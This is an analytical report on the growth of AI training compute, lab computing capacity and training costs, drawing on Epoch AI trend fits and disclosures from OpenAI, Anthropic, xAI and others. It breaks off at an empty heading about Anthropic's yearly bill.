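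OpenAI's rate describes 2012 to 2017 fairly well. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, fitted a line to 31 models from the same period and found a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a 95% range of 2.8 to 6.2. But that range is far too wide for a long forecast. Over the 65 months between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-4, compute would grow about 1,400 times if it doubled every 6.2 months, and almost ten million times if it doubled every 2.8. Even the slower rate, projected from AlphaGo Zero, gives nearly ten times the compute used for GPT-4.

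Sevilla and colleagues think the fast rate came from mixing two groups of models. In late 2015 a few large companies began to train models with 10 to 100 times the compute of everyone else's. A trend line that starts with ordinary models and ends with these larger ones is steep partly because of the jump between the two groups. From the end of 2017 to early 2022, the compute used to train the large models doubled only every 8.7 months. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that they first chose the large models by eye, and that a single trend that later slowed is also possible.

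Early growth started from a very low base. AlexNet was trained on two consumer graphics cards, and a company like Google could use several hundred times as many chips, largely with machines it already had. Another increase of that size required building large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that the need to build them slowed growth beyond about 10²² FLOP. Sevilla and colleagues also point to the chip shortage that began in 2020 and the difficulty of splitting a very large model among many machines.

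Cost mattered too, but growth stalled while spending was still far below Carey's ceiling of $20 billion for a technology company. By Lyzhov's figures, GPT-3 cost between $5 million and $12 million, less than a thousandth of that. To stay on the trend, spending on the largest run would have had to grow by a factor of six to nine each year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that it had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a range of 2.0 to 3.1. Several companies could have paid the $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion needed to stay on the trend in 2021, but they had no strong reason to. One commenter on Lyzhov's post argued that an even bigger model would need to bring in revenue or serve an experiment for which its size mattered. OpenAI had assumed "sufficient economic incentive" in its forecast, and that incentive was lacking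 for about three years.

Amodei and Hernandez were right about the direction. Compute grew 150-fold between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-4, far more than the six- or sevenfold growth that doubling every two years would have given. They also seem to have been right about the cause. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending, and lists larger clusters as the likely main cause since 2018.

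Garfinkel was right that such growth could not last, but his expectation of disappointing progress was less accurate. GPT-4 was trained with about one four-thousandth of the compute projected by the extrapolation, yet it was still a large advance on anything available in 2018.

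## Growth in training compute since 2018

Researchers have since measured the trend with hundreds of models instead of fifteen. Most of their estimates for the largest models since about 2018 show compute growing 3x to 5x a year, or doubling every five to eight months. OpenAI's trend, a doubling every 3.4 months, amounted to 11.5x a year. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from choices such as which models to count as large and whether to include two Go programs in the data.

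### The large-scale trend of 2022

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 "milestone" systems published between 1952 and 2022. Each system had to learn from data, have published experimental results, advance the state of the art and be notable in some way, for instance by having more than 1,000 citations. Papers from 2020 onwards were too new for the citation test, so the researchers used their own judgement. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training compute over time. To estimate the uncertainty in the slope, they repeated the fit a thousand times on random resamples of the data, each time multiplying every compute estimate by a random factor between a half and two.

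Across all the models from 2010 to early 2022, training compute doubled every 5.6 months, or 4.4x a year. Compute for the large-scale models grew more slowly, doubling every 9.9 months (95% interval 7.7 to 17.1), or 2.3x a year (range 1.6x to 3x). That fit used only 16 models. Another fit in the same paper, to 19 models from 2016 onwards, gives a doubling time of 10.7 months, with an interval reaching 25.6 months.

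Sevilla and colleagues counted a model as large-scale if its compute, on a logarithmic scale, was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems published within two years of it. They chose this cutoff to reproduce the selection they had first made by eye. Lowering it to 0.54 expands the group from 20 models to 32 and lengthens the doubling time from 10.3 months to 11.6, so the exact cutoff makes little difference. The researchers also warned that companies might not be publishing their largest models, which would make growth look slower than it was.

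### Choices that move the answer

Epoch AI has kept enlarging the same dataset, which by May 2024 had 333 compute estimates for notable models released since 2010, up from 98 in the 2022 paper. Epoch had also switched to its present top-ten definition of a frontier model. Under that definition, frontier compute grew 5.3x a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 4.9x to 5.7x. The old definition would have given 3.7x a year on the same data.

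Epoch AI prefers the new definition because outliers and small models affect it less. The old cutoff depends on the average and spread of all the models in the database, so adding a batch of small models can change which large ones qualify, but it doesn't change a top-ten list. Ten is arbitrary, but any list length from 5 to 20 gives a rate between 5.2x and 5.4x.

Epoch AI found strong evidence that growth in frontier training compute slowed around 2018, so a single rate for the whole period hides this change. The estimated rate after 2018 depends on how the trend line is fitted. The simplest fit is a line with one bend, and a more flexible one also lets the line jump to a new level at the bend. Each can include or exclude AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the two DeepMind programs that distort the trend.

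| Fit to frontier models | AlphaGo pair | Break | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rate from 2010 | either way | none | 5.3x | 4.9x–5.7x |
| Bend | dropped | January 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6x–4.9x |
| Bend and jump | dropped | August 2018 | 4.8x | 3.8x–6.0x |
| Bend | kept | January 2018 | 3.3x | 2.8x–4.1x |
| Bend and jump | kept | June 2018 | 4.4x | 3.7x–5.3x |

The four lowest rates apply only to the period after the break. Over five years, compute growing 4.8x a year would increase 6.5 times as much as compute growing 3.3x a year.

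The lowest rate, 3.3x, is the least convincing. It comes from fitting a line that can bend but not jump. The AlphaGo programs sit far above everything else just before the break, so the second half of the line has to start at that height and needs only a gentle slope to reach the models of 2024. If the second half can start lower, the rate rises to 4.4x. Epoch AI calls the 3.3x version the best fit in its main text but acknowledges in a footnote that the version with a jump scores better. Without the two AlphaGo programs, the versions score almost equally well.

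The dispute may also no longer have a basis, because Epoch AI's current table gives a much lower figure for AlphaGo Zero. That figure makes it only the fifth-largest model up to that date, and not an outlier.

The date of the break is also uncertain. Without the AlphaGo pair, the interval for the simple bend runs from October 2016 to August 2019. Growth rates estimated over short periods are even less certain. For all notable models between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI found growth of 4.4x a year, with an interval of 1.5x to 11.8x, which includes OpenAI's old trend.

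Language models grew differently because they started small. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5x a year from June 2017, when the transformer appeared, to May 2024. Growth among the ten largest slowed to 5.0x a year around mid-2020, with an interval of 3.1x to 7.3x. By then GPT-3 had matched the training compute of the largest models of any kind, so language models could no longer grow by catching up.

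Epoch AI recommended summarizing the growth in training compute as 4x to 5x a year overall, and about 4x a year for frontier models since 2018. That summary seems fair, although the fits are consistent with anything from 3x to 6x a year.

### Growth at each company

Epoch AI also fitted a line for each of three companies, using only models that were among the company's ten largest when released.

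| Company | Models since | Growth per year to May 2024 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2017 | 5.3x | 2.5x–10.2x |
| Google DeepMind | July 2012 | 4.9x | 3.8x–6.1x |
| Meta | July 2015 | 7.1x | 4.8x–10.1x |

The intervals are at the 90% level, though Epoch AI labels Meta's as 80% in one place. Google DeepMind's line includes earlier work by Google Brain and other Google researchers.

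OpenAI's series begins with the Dota 2 program that beat professional players one-on-one in August 2017. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 6.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with 3.8 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4o, from May 2024. Training compute rose 63,000-fold in those 6.75 years, or 5.1x a year, which is close to the fitted rate. For the flagship GPT models alone, the estimate is 10.9x a year, but it is based on only five models and its interval runs from 4x to 63x.

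The three companies' intervals overlap, so Meta's higher growth rate may not be real, and figures published since then don't support it. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, previewed in April 2025, used an estimated 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only 1.4 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B nine months earlier. Epoch AI's table lists no later Google model with more training compute than Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from December 2023, but this probably reflects a lack of disclosure by Google more than the size of its later training runs.

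Anthropic and xAI were too new in 2024 to show a trend, and there are still few data points for Anthropic. The table lists Claude 2 at 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in July 2023, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 2.7 × 10²⁵ eleven months later, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 3.3 × 10²⁵ in February 2025. Training compute grew 3.7x a year over the whole period, but nearly all of the growth came in the first eleven months. Most of Anthropic's frontier models reportedly stay within 10²⁶ FLOP, which is only about three times the compute used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

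xAI's figures rise from 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Grok-1 in November 2023 to 5.0 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 in July 2025. That is about 170-fold in twenty months, or more than 20x a year. It describes a newcomer with plenty of money buying its way to the front, and such a rate cannot outlast the catching up. Grok 4 took only 1.4 times as much compute as Grok 3, by the same table.

### More chips, longer runs, faster chips

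Training compute grows when developers use more chips, run them for longer or switch to faster ones. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of these factors for frontier models since 2018.

| Factor | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x–1.91x | 41% |
| Length of run | 1.53x | 1.37x–1.71x | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41x | 1.36x–1.48x | 27% |

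(The shares come from the logarithms of the rates, because the rates multiply.) Together the three factors give:

1.69 × 1.53 × 1.41 ≈ 3.65x a year

This is less than the 4.17x a year that Epoch AI measured directly for training compute, because the three trends come from different sets of models. A developer may publish the type of chip but not how many chips it used, or the number of chips but not how long the run took. When Epoch AI used only models with all three figures and multiplied them for each model before fitting the trend, it got 4.27x a year. The difference from 4.17x is well within the margin of error.

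Utilisation may have added a little to the growth in training compute. Among the 22 models with an estimate, utilisation grew 1.1x a year, though the interval includes no change.

Each factor's share of the growth depends more on the choice of models and start year than the total does. If the analysis covers the five largest models instead of the ten largest, the number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth. If the trend starts in 2017 instead of 2018, chip speed grows 1.6x a year instead of 1.4x. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that training runs have lengthened by 1.4x a year, but this growth will have to fade because runs much longer than a year are unlikely.

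The factors can combine differently in particular cases, such as GPT-4 and Grok 4. Published estimates put Grok 4's training compute at 24 times GPT-4's. GPT-4 reportedly used 25,000 A100s for 95 days, and Grok 4 used an estimated 246 million H100-hours, which is 4.3 times as many chip-hours on chips about 3.2 times as fast. Together, these account for about a 14-fold increase. The rest comes from utilisation, which is assumed to be about 33% for GPT-4 and implied to be 57% for Grok 4. The 57% figure is the doubtful part of the Grok 4 estimate. The chip-hour total also doesn't show whether xAI used 100,000 chips for 102 days or 200,000 for half as long.

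Labs that keep adding chips eventually need more than one cluster. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the compute for GPT-4.5 "was not available as part of one cluster". OpenAI spread the training run over several clusters, aiming for another tenfold jump. Epoch AI's table lists GPT-4.5 at 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, exactly ten times its figure for GPT-4.

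Using more chips and training for longer raise costs, while faster chips partly offset the increase. According to Epoch AI's dashboard of trends, updated in November 2026, training compute is growing 5x a year and training costs 3.5x a year. If both figures are right, each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much training compute as it did a year earlier, close to the 1.49x a year that the dashboard gives for AI chips since 2023.

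### The record models

The next table lists the models that held the record for training compute from 2016 on, according to Epoch AI's current estimates. It omits models that beat the previous record by less than 10%.

| Date | Model | Developer | FLOP | Multiple of previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | AlphaGo Lee | DeepMind | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 5.0x |
| September 2016 | GNMT (translation) | Google | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 3.5x |
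| May 2018 | ResNeXt-101 32x48d (images) | Facebook | 8.7 × 10²¹ | 1.3x |
| September 2019 | Megatron-BERT | Nvidia | 2.2 × 10²² | 2.5x |
| October 2019 | T5-11B | Google | 3.3 × 10²² | 1.5x |
| October 2019 | AlphaStar | DeepMind | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3.3x |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2.8x |
| August 2021 | Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | 3.7 × 10²³ | 1.2x |
| September 2021 | FLAN 137B | Google | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 5.4x |
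| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.3x |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 8.4x |
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.4x |
| February 2025 | Grok 3 | xAI | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 7.0x |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.4x |

Several entries are uncertain. If OpenAI's estimate of 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero were used, that model would have held the record from October 2017 until GPT-3, and the four rows between May 2018 and October 2019 would be removed. FLAN's figure looks too high, because Google made FLAN by further training the base model of LaMDA, and Epoch AI's estimate for LaMDA is only 3.6 × 10²³. Without FLAN, the next record after Jurassic-1 would have been Megatron-Turing NLG, by Microsoft and Nvidia, at 8.6 × 10²³ in October 2021. The figure for Grok 3 here is lower than Epoch AI's earlier figure of 4.6 × 10²⁶.

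The record for training compute has risen in large jumps separated by long pauses, so the growth rate depends heavily on the starting model. The rate up to Grok 4 is 5.4x a year starting from T5-11B, 4.2x from GPT-3 and 3.9x from GPT-4, even though T5-11B and GPT-3 are only seven months apart.

Epoch AI's newest headline figure for growth in training compute is 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The 2020 start raises the rate somewhat, because language models were still catching up with the rest of the field then. Epoch AI also says its trend line for the five largest models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. At 5x a year this takes 5.7 years, so the line appears to end in the second half of 2025. If so, even a dashboard updated in November 2026 provides little information about growth during 2026.

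### Testing 4x and 5x a year

Epoch AI tested its recommended growth rates of 4x and 5x a year by projecting training compute forward from GPT-3. For March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, the projections were 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ for the model. For Gemini Ultra in December 2023, the projections were 4 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵, compared with an estimate of 5 × 10²⁵.

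This is more a consistency check than a test, since Epoch AI calculated the rates from data that included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. A forecaster in June 2020 would have had only the earlier models, for which Epoch AI calculated growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. Starting from GPT-3, the first rate gives about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for March 2023, which is too low by a factor of 2.6. The second gives 7 × 10²⁵, which is too high by a factor of 3.3, and its estimate for December 2023 is nearly six times too high. These errors are small compared with OpenAI's, but they arose in less than four years.

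Grok 4 is a better test because xAI released it after Epoch AI's study. It came 2.3 years after GPT-4:

2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP × 4^2.3 ≈ 5.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP × 5^2.3 ≈ 8.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which almost exactly matches growth of 4x a year since GPT-4. The match is partly luck, because the plausible range for Grok 4 runs from 2.2 to 8.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That range corresponds to growth of 2.8x to 5x a year, even if the figure for GPT-4 is exactly right. The estimate is good evidence that the largest runs kept growing quickly until mid-2025, but it is too uncertain to distinguish 4x a year from 5x.

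### GPT-5 and the best model of the day

A month after Grok 4, OpenAI released GPT-5, which probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which had come out six months earlier. Epoch AI attributes this to a change in the returns from post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Once they learned to train reasoning models, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and it required far less additional compute because post-training had used so little.

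In Epoch AI's hypothetical example, a model costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could produce an equally good model from $20 million of pre-training. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold saving is based on limited data and varies from one test to another.

This explains why OpenAI could use less compute, but OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and got an even better model. Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time. Post-training needs many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a larger model, and good practice tasks, which take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, the nickname of an updated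 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and regarded this as "a big disaster". If the update took about as much compute as the original, GPT-4.5 had used eight times as much. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve to users, though Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered. All of this is inference from outside, since OpenAI has not published the compute for either model.

Epoch AI expected the reduction in training compute to be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. Starting at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training in eight months, and tripling it from there would double total training compute. xAI seems to have reached parity with Grok 4, for which it reported equal compute for reinforcement learning and pre-training. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would take more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5, unless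 shortages of data or practice tasks prevented it.

Other models followed the same pattern as GPT-5. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. That means compute grew by at most 1.6x a year for these models, compared with about 4x or 5x for the largest training runs. Epoch AI's current figures also put Llama 4 Behemoth below three times GPT-4's compute, though Epoch AI's newsletter gave it as an example of a model above that level that did not clearly beat its rivals.

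The largest training run shows how much compute a company was able and willing to put into one model. In 2018 OpenAI used it as a proxy for how powerful the best models were, and for several years the two rose together closely enough for this to work. From late 2024, however, reasoning models brought improvements that the size of the largest run did not reflect. Someone who looked only at GPT-5's smaller training run might also have wrongly concluded that computing power had stopped growing.

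### GPT-6 Astra and the line for December 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman described it as OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. He would not discuss its size or design, and did not answer when asked whether OpenAI had pre-trained a new base model. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment but gives no amounts. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI has not published the number of parameters.

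Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on roughly 100,000 or more of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) incorrectly gives the figure as 100,000 server racks in its text. Each of these racks holds 72 GPUs, so 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million, several times OpenAI's entire capacity in 2025.

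Without the length of the run, any estimate is loose. At 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per GPU, 40% utilisation and 100 days, the result is:

100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.40 × 100 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Sixty days at 30% utilisation would give 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 150 days at 50% would give 1.6 × 10²⁷. The true figure could fall outside this range because reinforcement learning usually achieves much lower utilisation, 8-bit arithmetic could double the speed, and Brockman may have meant only one stage of the training. He also said that much of the compute went into safety and alignment, and it is unclear how much of that counts as training compute.

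Even so, Epoch AI's prediction for GPT-6 has probably come true. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of these GPUs would exceed the estimated training compute of GPT-4.5 in 24 days. Astra may well have exceeded Grok 4's training compute too.

Astra nevertheless seems to be below the trend. Projected from GPT-4, 4x a year gives about 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP for September 2026, three times the central estimate for Astra. By the start of December 2026, 3.7 years after GPT-4, the lines reach:

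2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP × 4^3.7 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP

2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP × 5^3.7 ≈ 8.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP

No known training run comes near either figure. Grok 4 used a seventh of the lower one and a sixteenth of the higher. If Astra took 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and nobody has trained anything larger, the compute used in the largest run has grown by about 2.9x a year since GPT-4. But Google, Anthropic and xAI could each have trained a larger model in 2026 without publishing enough to show it, so the apparent slowdown may be partly due to labs disclosing less.

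Huang also wrote that 400,000 GPUs were to come online for OpenAI's next step. If they are the same type and OpenAI uses all of them for one 100-day run at 40% utilisation, the run would use 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the amount implied for December by growth of 4x a year. Growth of 5x a year would require about 940,000 GPUs.

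## The total capacity and spending of each laboratory

Of the five laboratories, OpenAI has been the most open about its total capacity. Friar, its finance chief, put it at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. That is a 9.5-fold increase in two years, or 3.1x a year. The 2023 figure is heavily rounded. If the true value was between 0.15 and 0.25 gigawatts, growth was between 2.8x and 3.6x a year.

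Friar did not specify the time of year, but beside these figures she listed annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of $2 billion, $6 billion and more than $20 billion. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter by capefearadvisors that draws on an audited statement leaked to the press, puts OpenAI's revenue for the whole of 2025 at $13.07 billion. The $20 billion must therefore be the rate near the end of the year, so the 1.9 gigawatts probably describes the end of 2025 too.

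OpenAI has not published a comparable total for 2026. Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, listed the company's suppliers in August but gave no capacity figure. Another year of 3.1x growth would bring OpenAI's capacity to nearly 6 gigawatts.

### What a gigawatt measures

A gigawatt is a billion watts. Capacity in gigawatts is the amount of electrical power the machines can draw, and how much computing they do with it depends on the chips.

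Some power figures cover only the chips and others cover the whole data centre, and mixing the two can mislead. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networks and cooling also need electricity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips had the computing speed of more than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts. OpenAI, with 1.9 gigawatts and the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, would then have had 19% of the power but only 11% of the computing speed. This is probably because the world figure counts only the chips and OpenAI's counts whole data centres, not because OpenAI's chips were that inefficient. Doubling the world figure to 20 gigawatts would reduce OpenAI's share of the power to 9.5%, close to its share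 of the speed.

The next table shows what 1.9 gigawatts could run if all the chips were of one type and the rest of the data centre used as much power as the chips.

| Chip | Rated power | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| K80, as rented by OpenAI in 2016 | 300 W | 3.2 million | 27,000 |
| V100 | 300 W | 3.2 million | 400,000 |
| A100 | 400 W | 2.4 million | 750,000 |
| H100 | 700 W | 1.4 million | 1.4 million |
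| GB200 | 1,200 W | 0.8 million | 2.0 million |

GB200s can do over 70 times as much arithmetic as K80s with the same electricity, so OpenAI's capacity in operations per second has grown faster than its capacity in gigawatts. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites a study by Pilz and colleagues in which the energy efficiency of AI supercomputers improved 1.34x a year. If the efficiency of OpenAI's machines improved at that rate, its computing speed grew about 17-fold from 2023 to 2025, or 4.1x a year, which is close to the growth in frontier training compute. But OpenAI used older chips as well as new ones, so its average efficiency may have improved at a different rate.

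The difference between chips can be even larger for inference. In Epoch AI's model of agent workloads, reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, one GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, which is an H100 with more memory. The GB300 draws about twice the power, so a gigawatt of GB300s would serve about four times as many agents. If GB300s reach only half their predicted throughput, as in the one test on a real model, and H200s reach all of theirs, a gigawatt of GB300s would serve about twice as many. OpenAI has also reported that its own inference chip, Jalapeño, has higher peak throughput per kilowatt than the commercial systems it was compared with. A laboratory that replaced its inference hardware with such chips could serve more people without adding power capacity.

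### What OpenAI's whole fleet could train

The 1.7 million H100-equivalents estimated in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* lie between the table's last two rows, as one would expect from a mixture of H100s and newer chips. A more cautious calculation treats all of them as H100s and assumes a utilisation of 30%:

1.9 × 10⁹ W ÷ (2 × 700 W) ≈ 1.36 million H100s

1.36 × 10⁶ × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.30 ≈ 4.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s

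5 × 10²⁶ FLOP ÷ 4.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s ≈ 1.24 × 10⁶ seconds, or 14 days

OpenAI's whole fleet could have done a training run the size of Grok 4's, the largest with a published estimate, in about two weeks. That is about 25 such runs in a full year. GPT-4.5's run, at an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would have taken six days. If the fleet had 1.7 million H100-equivalents, the Grok 4 run would take 11 or 12 days. OpenAI could not actually use the whole fleet for one run, because its machines are in many places and most are busy with other work.

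### Where the rest of the computing goes

Denain and Wu estimate that only about $0.5 billion of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other research work. The $5 billion does not include the cost of serving users.

The split between research and customers is clearer at Anthropic because it has published a prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. The prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), appeared on 26 October. OpenAI filed confidentially and, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, has delayed its listing until 2027. Tom's Hardware calculated the following split from Anthropic's accounts.

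| Use of compute at Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

The free-access and research rows are estimates. Anthropic runs all its machines as a single pool and does not disclose how it divides the cost between training, research and serving.

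At least two-thirds of Anthropic's compute bill in 2026 went to its own work (the bottom row). That work includes training, but also inference for reinforcement learning and for Anthropic's staff, who use Claude heavily. Heffernan's projection that inference will make up roughly two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026 could therefore be right even for a laboratory like Anthropic.

Customers' share might also have been larger with more chips available. Anthropic told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its supply of compute. It could have sold more access to Claude by giving its researchers fewer chips, so the split partly reflects how many sales it was willing to give up for research.

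### Capacity in operation and capacity under contract

In April 2026 OpenAI claimed 10 gigawatts, which makes sense only as capacity it had signed for or planned. To have that much in operation, OpenAI would have had to quintuple its capacity in about four months and would have been using something like half of the world's AI hardware. Its agreements with Oracle, SB Energy and Cerebras come to more than 6 gigawatts, and its large contracts with Microsoft and Amazon would add to that.

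Contracted capacity is a poor guide to what will be running on a given date, because it still includes delayed sites that aren't operating yet. Tangermann, in *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, cites reporting that roughly half of the data centres due to open in the United States faced delay or cancellation, partly because electrical components were scarce.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

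The usual figure for Anthropic's capacity, 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, comes from its competitor OpenAI. According to Tangermann, it appeared in a memo obtained by Bloomberg, in which OpenAI boasted that its lead over Anthropic was "materially ahead and widening". OpenAI had an obvious reason to choose a low number. In its reply, as Tangermann quotes it, Anthropic defended its "disciplined approach to scaling infrastructure" and did not dispute the figure.

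Epoch AI judged that Anthropic had significantly less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, though probably more than a million H100-equivalents. If Anthropic got as much computing speed per gigawatt as OpenAI, the estimated 1.4 gigawatts would equal about 1.25 million H100s. The two estimates are consistent, but Anthropic's prospectus can't be used to check them because it gives no figures in gigawatts.

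| Laboratory | Operating capacity | Who gives the figure | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.9 GW in 2025, about 1.7 million H100-equivalents | OpenAI; conversion by Epoch AI | Good for the power, fair for the conversion |
| Anthropic | 1.4 GW in 2025, probably over 1 million H100-equivalents | OpenAI, in a leaked memo; chip estimate by Epoch AI | Fair |
| xAI | at least 0.14 GW in mid-2025 | Calculated from Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 | Only a rough lower limit |
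| Google DeepMind | No separate company figure | None | Unknown share of Google's machines |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | No separate company figure | None | Unknown share of Meta's machines |

The figure for xAI assumes that it trained Grok 4 on 100,000 H100s. If it used 200,000, the lower limit is 0.28 gigawatts. Either way, xAI must have had additional machines to run experiments and serve users.

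xAI used to be unusual in owning most of the hardware it used. SpaceX has since acquired it, and SpaceX now rents Nvidia chips to Anthropic. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts these deals at up to $120.5 billion through 2029. They will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers everything, which Tom's Hardware expects in December 2026. That is $37 billion a year, about twice what Anthropic spent on all its compute in the first nine months of 2026. A large part of SpaceX's hardware will thus be working for one of xAI's competitors, and counting it as xAI's capacity would be a mistake.

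Epoch AI has tried to make comparable estimates for all five laboratories at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes these estimates, which are based on power disclosures where a laboratory has made them and otherwise on financial filings, analysts' estimates and Epoch AI's own study of large data centres. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains that each calculation is run many times with different plausible inputs. The median result is the estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the limits of a 90% interval.

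Estimates of a laboratory's capacity depend partly on which machines they include. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines for some Microsoft products, and before 2026 OpenAI received 20% of the revenue from these products without paying for the computing. Epoch AI leaves these machines out of OpenAI's total. In its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Epoch AI estimates that such decisions may change a developer's figure by around 10–25%.

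### Why a parent company's capital spending is a poor guide

Google and Meta publish their capital expenditure, the money they put into data centres and other long-lasting assets. These sums are not the same as the compute budgets of Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, even though both companies own enormous numbers of chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

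Google rents a large portion of its computing power to other firms and uses more for its other products. Anthropic alone has agreed to buy at least $114.5 billion of Google's computing by July 2033. When Google buys machines for Anthropic, the purchase counts as Google's capital expenditure, although none of that spending is for DeepMind. Anthropic's rent for the machines later counts as Anthropic's compute spending, so adding Google's capital expenditure to Anthropic's compute budget would count the same machines twice.

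Capital expenditure also differs from a laboratory's annual costs because it pays for equipment that lasts for years. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centres in one year and gives a fifth of the machines to its AI laboratory. If the equipment lasts five years, the laboratory's share costs $4 billion a year before electricity and staff, a twenty-fifth of the company's original outlay.

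### The cost of the largest training runs

Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of the largest training runs grew 2.4x a year (90% interval 2.0x to 3.1x), doubling every nine or ten months. For each frontier model, they took the price of the chips, servers and network used, counted only the share that matched the part of the hardware's useful life consumed by the run, and added electricity, which made up only a few per cent of the total. For GPT-4 and Gemini, they also estimated the cost of staff, which ran to tens of millions of dollars and was comparable to the cost of the chips.

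The faster rate on Epoch AI's current dashboard, 3.5x a year, may reflect a different choice of models and years.

Cottier and colleagues expected the largest training run to cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. Grok 4, at an estimated $490 million in July 2025, was roughly on course. At 2.4x growth a year, the cost would reach $1 billion about ten months later. It is unknown whether any laboratory has since spent that much on a run, because published cost estimates for newer frontier models are lacking.

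### Anthropic's yearly bill

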